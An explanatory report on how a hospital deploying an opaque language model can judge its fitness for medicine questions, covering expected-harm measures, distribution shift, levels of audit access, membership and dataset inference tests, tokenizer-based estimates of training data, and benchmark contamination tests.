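# Judging whether an AI model is fit for high-stakes use without knowing its training data

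## What does a deployer need to establish, and what can it observe?

Hospitals, law firms, banks and public bodies now run services on large language models that other companies built. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The organisation that puts such a model to use is its *deployer*, and it usually knows little about the text the model learned from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that outsiders know little about how developers build most advanced models, and it cites several studies that found disclosure about training data limited and inconsistent. Developers withhold some of this information to protect trade secrets. An *opaque model* is one whose training data the deployer cannot inspect and knows little about. The deployer has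 to judge whether such a model is good enough for work in which a mistake can injure a patient or cause a borrower to lose their home.

Suppose a hospital wants to let patients ask an AI model about their medicines through its online portal. The model it is considering is proprietary, and the hospital can use it only through an API (application programming interface), which lets the hospital's software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Patients will ask whether to take a tablet with food, what to do about a missed dose, or whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner. Some will write at night from a phone and misspell the drug's name, and a few will have taken a serious overdose.

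Real health systems are close to this. In April 2026 the US health system Vanderbilt Health began rolling out a portal assistant that runs on an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud. The assistant asks follow-up questions about a symptom or a medication and drafts a message to the care team, but it gives no medical advice. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut and the company K Health created PatientGPT, which does more. Its tasks include using the patient's record to answer questions and flagging possible medication interactions, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026).

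### Fitness as expected harm

A model has *fitness* for a stated use if its errors, on the cases it will meet in that use, are rare and mild enough. Frequency and severity both count, as they do in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which defines risk by combining an event's probability with the size of its consequences. To put this in a formula, sort the hospital's questions into kinds. For each kind k, let p be its share of all questions, e the model's error rate on it, and s the average severity of an error. The expected harm per question is then

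H = Σₖ pₖ × eₖ × sₖ

The hospital can estimate the shares from past portal messages and the error rates by testing. Clinicians judge severity, and they already have a scale for it. The index of NCC MERP (2022), the US coordinating council on medication errors, runs from category A, circumstances that could cause an error, to category I, an error that may have contributed to a death. Between them, category C is an error that reached the patient without harm, and category F is an error that required a new or longer hospital stay and may have caused temporary harm. An error of omission counts as reaching the patient, so the scale covers a missing warning as well as a wrong dose. The index ranks the categories but doesn't weight them, so the hospital must decide how many nuisances are as bad as one admission.

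Some invented numbers show why the sum is worth the trouble.

| Kind of question | Share of questions | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B | Severity of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use (food, storage, a missed dose) | 90% | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| Interactions with other medicines | 9% | 5% | 5% | 10 |
| Possible overdose or severe reaction | 1% | 10% | 2% | 200 |

Model A is more accurate than model B, with wrong answers on 2.35% of all questions compared with 3.17% for B. But A's expected harm per question is higher, at 0.018 + 0.045 + 0.200 = 0.263 compared with 0.027 + 0.045 + 0.040 = 0.112 for B. About three quarters of A's harm comes from 1% of the questions. Some recent tests count high-risk errors separately from ordinary wrong answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) does this using clinicians' labels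 for the answer options of 200 radiology questions.

Severity also depends on the setting in which the model is used. A wrong answer does less damage if a pharmacist reads it before the patient does, so a model's fitness can only be judged for a particular use. The formula also doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. NIST leaves that to the organisation and the rules of its sector. It recommends comparing the model with a human baseline, but concedes that one is hard to construct. For the hospital, the baseline might be a nurse's reply the next morning. It might also be a consumer chatbot, since about a third of US adults already turn to chatbots for health information, according to a poll cited by the American Hospital Association.

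A low total is not sufficient, however, and fitness here carries three further conditions.

Results must be acceptable in each group of patients. If the model errs on 2% of questions from the 95% of patients who write in English and on 12% from everyone else, the average error rate is 2.5%, which looks fine. Such a gap is plausible because model performance tends to fall in languages that are scarcer in the training data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The person at risk may also not be the user, as when a parent asks on behalf of a child.

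The hospital needs a separate limit on the rate of errors in the most severe categories. In a weighted sum of benefits and harms, many small improvements can offset a death, and the weights are guesses. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician interviewed in *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026), said of a chatbot that works 95% of the time and fails in the extreme cases that "those are the ones where you want it to work."

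The results must also continue to hold as medicines, guidance, patients and the system around the model change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists hidden instructions, filters, retrieval sources and the routing of requests between models among the settings that can alter behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same.

### How training data shapes a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token in billions or trillions of examples by assigning a probability to every possible token. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to make the actual next token more probable. Over weeks or months, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and much else that helps with prediction. In *post-training*, the developer turns this base model into an assistant by training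 it on chosen examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

The pretraining data matters to the hospital mainly because pretraining rewards the likely continuation, whether or not it is true. The data contains plenty of material on a common drug about which thousands of sources agree, and much less on a recently approved one. If the recommended dose changed after the developer collected the data, most of what the model learned may favour the old dose. The post-training data also matters because it influences whether the assistant asks about kidney disease before answering.

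Models can go beyond their training data by combining and extending what they have learned, and a deployer can supply current text along with the question. Vanderbilt Health does this with its triage protocols, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Still, if the hospital knew what was in the training data, it would know where to expect trouble.

A model is most likely to fail when the cases it meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. This difference is called *distribution shift*. If X is the input (here, the patient's question and record) and Y is the outcome the system should get right (here, the correct answer), a shift is any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), meaning how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift, the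 inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is used for older ones. In label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but presents the same way at both. In concept shift, which *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) also defines, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a new safety warning makes last year's answer to a patient's question wrong.

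A shift is seldom obvious. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring such shifts, describes the clinical danger as "silent failures", in which a system keeps producing predictions without warning although its statistical assumptions no longer hold. An analyst with the training data could compare it with the hospital's own cases and look for gaps. The deployer of an opaque model has only the hospital's cases, but it can compare the cases in a test with those that arrive in use. That comparison matters just as much when the deployer decides how far to trust the test.

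### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) groups outsiders by how much of an AI system they can access. Its categories are described below from the hospital's perspective, with "grey-box" narrowed to the form of access that matters most for tests of training data.

| Access | What the outsider has | What it can do | Does the hospital have it? |
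|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | Run test questions; search for inputs that provoke failures | Yes |
| Grey-box | Also the probabilities the model assigns to tokens | Measure how expected a given text is to the model; guide the search for failures | Depends on the supplier |
| Weights | The whole model, to run and modify | Study its internals; train it further; search for failures far more efficiently | Only if the developer releases them |
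| Information about development | Data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Examine the data for gaps; trace faults to their source; aim tests at likely weak spots | Usually fragments |

The last row differs in kind from the rows above it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to a model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing as separate dimensions. A hospital could download a model's weights and still not know what was in the training data. The title of Casper and colleagues' paper states one side of an ongoing dispute over whether black-box testing can ever be enough.

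Grey-box access is becoming rarer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the main proprietary APIs returned for models released up to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude models had never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but not at 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five, and only in some configurations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints it could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned probabilities on request. The hospital should therefore plan on black-box access, which is also all that most outside evaluators of leading models get, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

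In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) point out that many academic audits call themselves black-box but assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An outsider who cannot see inside the model cannot check that assumption. Le Merrer and Tredan add that a model's operator may want to pass the audit and may adjust the model's answers to do so.

However, a deployer has resources that an outside auditor usually lacks. For a business that uses someone else's model, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists logs, the instructions in force, the document stores from which the system retrieves text, and records of the actions it took. (The paper calls this position "grey-box", a term that can also mean access to token probabilities.) The hospital also has its patients' past questions, and staff who can say what the right answers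 were.

### Reading the score of a test

Many tests give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. One is *membership inference*, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. A higher score means that the text looks more like training data. Suppose a researcher tries such a test on nine texts, already knowing which were in the training data. The four that were in it score 9, 7, 6 and 3. The other five score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

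To classify each text, the researcher picks a threshold, say 6. Three of the four training texts reach it, so the *true positive rate* is 75%. One of the five other texts also reaches it, so the *false positive rate* is 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false positive but identifies only one of the four training texts. The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random other text. The training text scores higher in 15 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score would give 1.

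The practical value of a test with an AUC of 0.75 depends on how rare the positives are. If the same test, with the threshold at 6, is run on 1,000 texts of which 20 were in the training data, it flags 15 of those 20 and also 196 of the other 980, so 93% of the texts it flags were not in the training data. A useful report of such a test therefore gives the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate as well as the AUC. The same measures apply to clinical prediction tools, where a positive case is a patient who goes on to develop the condition.

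### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that how much access an outsider needs depends on the question being asked. People who worry about opaque models tend to conflate three questions.

*Membership inference* tries to determine whether a single text was in the training data. *Dataset inference* pools many weak signals to judge whether a whole collection was, such as a publisher's archive or a set of patient records.

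A deployer needs to establish whether the benchmark scores a developer advertises are inflated. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. If its questions or answers, or close variants of them, were in the training data, the benchmark is *contaminated*, and a high score may partly reflect memory. A *contamination probe* is a test for signs of this in the model's behaviour.

*Will the model work here?* A *domain audit* is a structured test of a model on the tasks, inputs and users of one field. *Local validation* is a domain audit that uses the deployer's own cases, with known correct outcomes. The hospital would use real portal questions for which its pharmacists have determined the correct answers.

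Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the hospital learns that the official leaflet for a blood thinner was in the training data, the model may still give the wrong dose because it also learned from older leaflets and forum posts. If the leaflet was absent, the model may have learned every fact in it from textbooks. Either way, the hospital has learned nothing about the model's score on a pharmacy exam, unless the exam's questions were also in the data.

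If a model's exam score is inflated because it had seen the questions, the exam should be discounted, but the model may still be competent at the job. Even if the model hadn't seen the questions, a good score shows only that it can answer exam questions, which professionals write in full sentences with the relevant facts included. A frightened patient may leave out facts or write unclearly.

Local validation comes closest to measuring what the hospital needs to know, but a good result doesn't show whether the developer trained on copyrighted books or private records, which may matter to the hospital's lawyers. Local validation can also be contaminated. If the hospital draws its test cases from a teaching collection it once put online, the model may have been trained on the answers.

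## Can a deployer find out what was in the training data?

The hospital's pharmacists might want to know whether the model learned from the current official leaflet for a blood thinner. Its lawyers might worry that the training data includes a batch of clinic letters that leaked some years ago. Both could use membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers call these tests *attacks* because an outsider could use one that works to breach privacy by finding out whose records a model had learned from.

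### Two hypotheses about one text

Membership inference is a hypothesis test of whether a text, x, was in a model's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define the hypotheses with an imagined coin flip. A developer has collected data that includes x and flips a coin before training. If it lands heads, the developer deletes x, and if it lands tails, x stays in. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the training data did not include x, and the alternative, H₁, is that it did.

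If the tester rejects H₀ whenever the score of x reaches a threshold τ, then

false positive rate = P(score ≥ τ | H₀)

true positive rate = P(score ≥ τ | H₁)

Both probabilities are taken over all the models that training could have produced, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data. The false positive rate is therefore how often the leaflet would still score at least τ if the developer trained the model over and over without the leaflet.

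### What the tests measure

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts in its training data, and nearly every score builds on this. The basic quantity is the *loss*, the average surprise per token:

L(x) = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If a text has five tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to −7.93, so the loss is 1.59.

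A text may have a low loss because it was in the training data or because it is easy to predict. "Take one tablet twice a day with food" will have a low loss under any good model, whether or not that exact sentence was in its data. Most of the other scores are designed to correct for this. In the table, the first four definitions come from Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, and the signs are set so that a higher score always suggests the text was in the training data.

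| Score | Formula | How it allows for easy text | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | −L(x) | It doesn't | Token probabilities |
| Compression-normalised loss | −L(x) / zlib(x) | Divides by the text's size after compression with the program zlib | Token probabilities |
| Min-K% | Mean of log p over the K% least likely tokens | Ignores the easy tokens | Token probabilities |
| Reference difference | L_ref(x) − L(x) | Subtracts the loss from that of a second model, trained without x | Token probabilities from both models |
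| Likelihood ratio (LiRA) | P(L(x) given H₁) / P(L(x) given H₀) | Compares the loss with those of many similar models, trained with and without x | Token probabilities, and the means to train those models |
| N-gram coverage | Share of the rest of x that the model reproduces from its opening | It doesn't, except that long matches are rare by chance | Text output only |

With K at 40, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the two least likely of the five tokens above, which gives a score of (−2.30 − 4.61) / 2 = −3.45. A text the model was not trained on usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text should raise those probabilities in particular.

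LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, comes closest to the textbook test. Suppose a tester trains 128 models much like the target, each on a random half of one pool of data, so that about 64 of them trained on the leaflet and 64 did not. The tester uses the leaflet's losses in the first group to estimate what to expect under H₁, and its losses in the second to estimate what to expect under H₀. If the target model's loss on the leaflet is 1.8, and losses near 1.8 are three times as common in the first group as in the second, the ratio is 3. A hospital can't run this attack, because the tester must know roughly how the developer built the model and on what sort of data, and must pay to train the 128 models.

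Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, designed their method for models that return only text. The tester gives the model the first half of a document and asks it to continue, 50 or 100 times over. For each continuation, the tester finds every run of at least L words that also occurs in the real second half:

coverage = (words of the second half that lie in such a run) / (all words of the second half)

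If the second half has 100 words and a continuation reproduces one run of 12 words and another of 8, the continuation's coverage is 0.20. The document's score can be the highest or the average coverage among the continuations.

This is the only score in the table that a deployer can compute with black-box access. Even an API that returns token probabilities may return them only for text the model writes, not for a leaflet the hospital sends in.

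### Results on models with public training data

To measure how accurate these tests are, researchers need models whose training data is public. In 2024, Duan and colleagues used the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. They ran five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 in every part of the Pile except code from GitHub. On PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers and the part most relevant to the hospital, the best AUC for the largest model was 0.559.

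Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, developers train large models on enormous collections, usually for about one pass (an *epoch*), so a single text leaves little trace. Second, texts in the training data (members) share wording with texts outside it (non-members), which makes the two hard to tell apart. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the PubMed Central papers held out of training also occurred somewhere in the training data.

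Those tests may have been too weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models so that they could run LiRA properly. Against models trained for one epoch on an amount of data typical for their size, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC ranged only from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repetition made a bigger difference, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it.

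Two newer benchmarks tested methods that need less computation, using carefully matched texts. In *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the members are texts that a model had processed by a given point in training, and the non-members are texts it had not yet processed. Because the developer had shuffled the data, the two groups differ only by chance. None of six tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

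*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using texts matched for wording and, where possible, for quality and date. The best average AUC was 0.68, from compression-normalised loss, one of the oldest and simplest scores. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on curated sets of maths problems but 0.59 on everything else. Success on maths sets matters for checking benchmark scores, but official leaflets and clinic letters look more like the other texts.

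*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much of the difficulty would remain even with ideal access. The researchers re-ran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model. They first assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty. From each pair, they randomly chose one document to replace some of the original training text and held out the other. The original developer's released model had been trained on the same data apart from these replacements, so it could serve as an almost perfect reference, which no real tester would have.

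For documents that the model trained on once, the comparison with this reference model gave an AUC of 0.767 and identified 3.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Without any reference model, the best AUC was 0.566, and no score identified more than 1.6% of the training documents at the same false positive rate, so these tests flagged training documents only slightly more often than other documents.

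Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the reference comparison detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Papers that appeared more often were also much easier to detect. At the same false positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although the last figures come from about 100 pairs each. A leaflet that dozens of websites have copied should therefore be easier to detect than a clinic letter.

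These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may retain more of their training data. But size alone may not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues found that average AUC rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, then only to 0.61 at 32 billion.

### Why earlier tests seemed to work

Several earlier papers had reported AUCs between about 0.7 and 0.9, some of them on commercial models. The researchers didn't know the training data, so they used dates to sort texts into presumed members and non-members. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the presumed members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and the non-members are articles from 2023 or later, written after the tested models were trained.

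However, old and new articles also differ in other ways. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by counting words, without using a language model. Its AUC was 0.99. The most useful words were years, such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA, a similar benchmark made of book excerpts, the classifier reached 0.94, more than the 0.88 that the benchmark's creators reported for their membership test on GPT-3. There it relied partly on formatting, such as how often "didn't" appeared in place of "did not".

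Matching the dates isn't always enough. Meeus and colleagues compared books with similar original publication years that were added to Project Gutenberg, an online library, before or after a model's release. Even after they removed the first and last tenth of each book, where the library puts its standard notices, a classifier using word counts could distinguish the two groups with an AUC of 0.89.

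Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* how this misleads a membership test. They replaced the old articles in WikiMIA with Wikipedia text that the Pythia developers had held out of training. Neither group was then in the training data, so a sound test should have scored 0.5, but Min-K% scored 0.7.

A tester also cannot correct for a mismatch by subtracting a fixed amount from the results, because the effect differs between methods. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their samples of web pages about mathematics, the AUC of plain loss rose by 0.29 and that of compression-normalised loss fell by 0.31. Cleaning up the data can itself cause a mismatch, because removing held-out texts that overlap heavily with the training data leaves an unusual set. This may explain the one success in the 2024 study of the Pile, since Meeus and colleagues could separate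 its GitHub samples by word counts alone, with an AUC of 0.68.

N-gram coverage, the method that needs only text, has the same problem. It had an AUC of 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on an updated date-split benchmark. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, so that the topics matched, and the AUC fell to 0.55.

A hospital could easily repeat the mistake by comparing leaflets from before the model's release with newer ones. The newer leaflets would name new drugs and follow new templates, and those differences alone might make the older ones appear to have been in the training data.

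### The missing false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that even a much better test could not provide convincing evidence about a commercial model, because outsiders can't work out the test's false positive rate. That would require a sample from the null hypothesis, meaning models trained with the same developer's methods and data but without the text in question. Outsiders don't know the methods or the data, and training such models would cost far too much.

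Testers usually run the test on other texts that they know the model didn't train on, and count the false alarms. This measures how one model responds to many texts, rather than how many possible models would respond to one text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case. Suppose that half of the models that never trained on the leaflet give it a loss of 0, and the other half give it a loss of 1. Every other unseen text always has a loss of 1. A tester who treats any loss below 0.5 as a sign of membership would see no false alarms on the other texts, even though the actual false positive rate for the leaflet is 50%.

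A more careful tester might compare texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, when style has had no time to change. But the developer may have collected that source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the texts were in the training data. A tester could also compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, but training data also includes what other people write in response to a published text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still favour the real text over the Osborne version, because it had learned about Harry Potter from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

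Zhang and colleagues are concerned with proof that would satisfy a court. A hospital choosing a model doesn't need proof that strong and might accept a rough indication. But it would need at least a rough error rate to interpret the result, and the swapped Wikipedia articles show how far off a reasonable-looking estimate can be.

Most ways to get a sound error rate require planning before the model exists. A developer can leave a random portion of its data out of training, as the makers of the Pile did. Testers can then try a method fairly by comparing that portion with the rest, although the error rate may not carry over to other models.

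A publisher can also plant a unique random sequence, called a *canary*, in its pages. Suppose the hospital adds a hidden code to its online medicines guide, drawn at random from 1,000 possible codes. When a new model comes out, the hospital scores all 1,000 codes and checks where the real one ranks. If the model never trained on the guide, the real code is no different from the other 999, so its chance of landing in the top 10 is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, for a rank of k or better among N candidates,

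false positive rate ≤ k / N

This bound requires no knowledge of how the developer trained the model. It does assume that the choice was truly random and that nobody has quoted the code elsewhere. Watermarking, which uses a secret random key to influence a text's choice of words, works on a similar principle. Neither method helps with texts that are already public, and the canary test as Zhang and colleagues describe it needs token probabilities.

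They also accept verbatim extraction as evidence. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce several distinctive sentences of a clinic letter, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The hospital could try this through an ordinary API, but it would learn very little from a failed attempt, because a model can be trained on a text without being able to reproduce it.

### Testing a whole collection

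The lawyers' question concerns a batch of letters, which makes it a case for dataset inference, and here the statistics are kinder. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a document once shifted its score, relative to its held-out partner, by 0.71 standard deviations on average. Individual results vary too much for a verdict on one document. The average over n pairs varies less, by a factor of √n, so the shift becomes 0.71√n standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, a one-sided test needs about 2.49 standard errors:

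n ≈ (2.49 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

So 13 pairs are enough, as Banaei and colleagues confirmed by resampling their data. They needed 87 pairs when they used a weaker reference, the published version of the model from before this training stage.

Maini and colleagues designed a procedure for real disputes, such as one between an author and a developer. The author supplies a suspect set of published texts and a held-out set of the same kind that the developer could not have obtained. The tester divides each set in half and computes 52 membership scores, many of them slight variants of one another, for every text in the first halves. The tester then fits a linear model to find which scores best separate suspect from held-out texts. Finally, the tester applies the linear model's weights to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the two sets' average scores differ, which they shouldn't if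 the suspect texts were not in the training data.

With 1,000 texts per set, the procedure detected the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile at a significance threshold of 0.1. It produced no false positives when both sets came from outside the training data. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough.

All this depends on the held-out texts closely matching the texts being tested. Random noise averages out as the number of texts grows, but a systematic difference between the two sets does not, so a larger sample can make a wrong answer look more certain. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with a set of Stack Exchange posts, none of which their model had trained on. The test classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. One reason is that the model had trained on other papers from the same archive, which raised the probability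 it assigned to these 13.

The hospital has no suitable held-out set for the official leaflets, because every approved leaflet is public and a draft differs from the final version. It has a better chance with its own letters. If the leak took a roughly random part of the archive, unleaked letters from the same clinics and months are close to an ideal comparison. However, the procedure needs the model's loss on each text, and Maini and colleagues expect a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, to get access to those losses from the developer. The lawyers might therefore get an answer during a legal dispute, but the pharmacists have no similar way to get one.

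### Estimating the make-up of the data

The proportions of different kinds of text in the training data may be more useful for judging fitness than individual texts. A hospital with many Vietnamese-speaking patients, for example, would want to know how much Vietnamese text the model trained on. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds a clue to these proportions in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers of closed models often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate their costs.

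Most language models use byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, which for English text means single characters, and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a body of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then recounts and repeats, tens of thousands of times. The published tokenizer lists the merges in order, which shows which pair was the most frequent at each step.

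Suppose a tokenizer was trained on a mix of English and code. An analyst takes a sample of each and counts how often three pairs occur (the numbers are invented).

| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 10 |
| ; + line break | 0 | 25 |
| ( + ) | 0 | 17 |

Let α be the share of code. If the first merge on the list is the semicolon with the line break, that pair must have been more common than t + h, so 25α ≥ 30(1 − α) + 10α, and α is at least 67%. If t + h comes next, ahead of the brackets, then 30(1 − α) + 10α ≥ 17α, and α is at most 81%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. For n categories with shares α₁ to αₙ, each merge m adds a condition for every competing pair p:

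Σᵢ αᵢ × countᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ × countᵢ(p)

The analyst's samples differ from the developer's data, so some of these conditions will conflict. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the shares that violate the conditions least.

Hayase and colleagues tested their method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of text. Its estimates were typically off by around 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages, and by about 1.3 points for mixtures of five broad types of English-language material (web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia). Random guesses for the English-language material were off by roughly 20 points. The researchers then estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text used to train the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code.

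These figures describe the data that trained the tokenizer, which may differ from the data that trained the model. For example, the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer are a copy of GPT-3.5's. The method also estimates only the categories for which the analyst supplies samples. Languages have very distinct letter patterns, but clinical English has most of the same patterns as other English, so the proportion of medical text would probably be much harder to recover, and the proportion about blood thinners harder still.

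*Data proportion detection* starts from the model's output instead. The tester samples a large amount of text from the model, sorts it by language or subject, and uses each category's share to estimate its share of the training data. This makes some sense for a base model, because pretraining teaches it to imitate the statistics of its data. But the hospital has access only to the finished assistant. Post-training has changed what that assistant writes about, and the prompt affects it too, so it is hard to say what the shares would measure.

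The hospital can more easily test how recent the model's knowledge is. It can list changes with known dates, such as withdrawn drugs, new warnings and revised dose limits, and ask about each one with web search and document retrieval turned off. If the answers are reliable for changes up to one spring and out of date for later ones, the model's knowledge of medicines probably ends around then. The test is worth doing even if the developer states a cutoff date. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may update a model without changing the official date, and that OpenAI acknowledges that its data may include material from after the stated cutoff.

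But one date can't describe all of the model's training data. The developer may have collected news last year and a medical site three years ago, and old versions of a page remain in the data alongside new ones. A wrong answer about a rare drug may mean only that the data contained little about it. The hospital also can't easily tell which version of a particular leaflet the model learned from. The harder Wikipedia benchmark tested almost exactly this task, and n-gram coverage did little better than chance for GPT-4o.

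### What an answer would be worth

Suppose that the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a given letter was in the training data. It has a test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, which is what Banaei and colleagues achieved when they combined two scores and used their near-perfect reference. The test comes back positive. The probability that the letter was in the training data is now

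(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.014 ≈ 36%

Even after a positive result, the letter probably was not in the training data. A negative result is even less informative, lowering the probability that it was from 10% to 9.6%.

Knowing for certain whether a document was in the training data would help the lawyers a great deal but the pharmacists hardly at all. In the same experiment, training on a document once raised the probability the model gave each of its tokens by about 2% on average. For scientific papers the model had not trained on, the increase was about 4%, because it had trained on similar papers. It took 32 copies of a paper to roughly double the probability of each token. A single copy of a leaflet in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model can state the dose correctly.

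Membership also depends on exact wording. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training texts, the tests classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. An edit that small can leave the advice in a patient leaflet unchanged or, if it alters a digit, may make a dose dangerous.

Estimates of the data's make-up and age are cruder, but they can guide the hospital's own testing. If the tokenizer suggests that the data included very little Vietnamese text, the pharmacists can write more test questions in Vietnamese. If the model's answers omit last year's safety warnings, they can write more questions about recent warnings.

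## Can a deployer tell whether a benchmark score is inflated?

The developer of the model the hospital is considering may advertise a score of 94% on a pharmacist licensing exam. If copies of the exam were on the web when the developer collected its data, the model may have trained on the questions, the answers or both. The hospital would like to know whether that happened and how much it raised the score.

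Whether a model trained on benchmark questions and whether that training raised its score require separate evidence. A model can train on a question and answer it no better afterwards. It can also gain from a paraphrase or a bare answer list that no search for matching text would connect with the benchmark. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, points out that even proof of overlap does not show what the same model would have scored without the leak.

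### Testing whether the exam was in the data

A benchmark is an easier target than a single leaflet, because it contains hundreds or thousands of texts in a fixed published order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, make use of that order. In many benchmarks, the order of the questions means nothing, so a model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer the published order to any other. A model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which. The tester computes the log-probability that the model gives the whole file, shuffles the questions m times, and computes it again for each shuffle:

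p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

If the model finds none of 99 random shuffles more probable than the published order, p is 1/100. For a model that never trained on the file, the published order is just one more shuffle, so a result this low will occur at most 1% of the time. The test therefore has an exact false positive rate, which tests on single texts lack. Tests that use a randomly chosen canary have one for the same reason.

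Getting a very small p-value would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also designed a faster version. It cuts the file into blocks, shuffles the questions within each block, and uses a t-test to check whether the published order is more probable than the average shuffle. Its false positive rate is only approximately correct.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. A further experiment showed that reliable detection required about four copies. Applied to four public models of the time, the test found little sign of contamination apart from a borderline result for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions.

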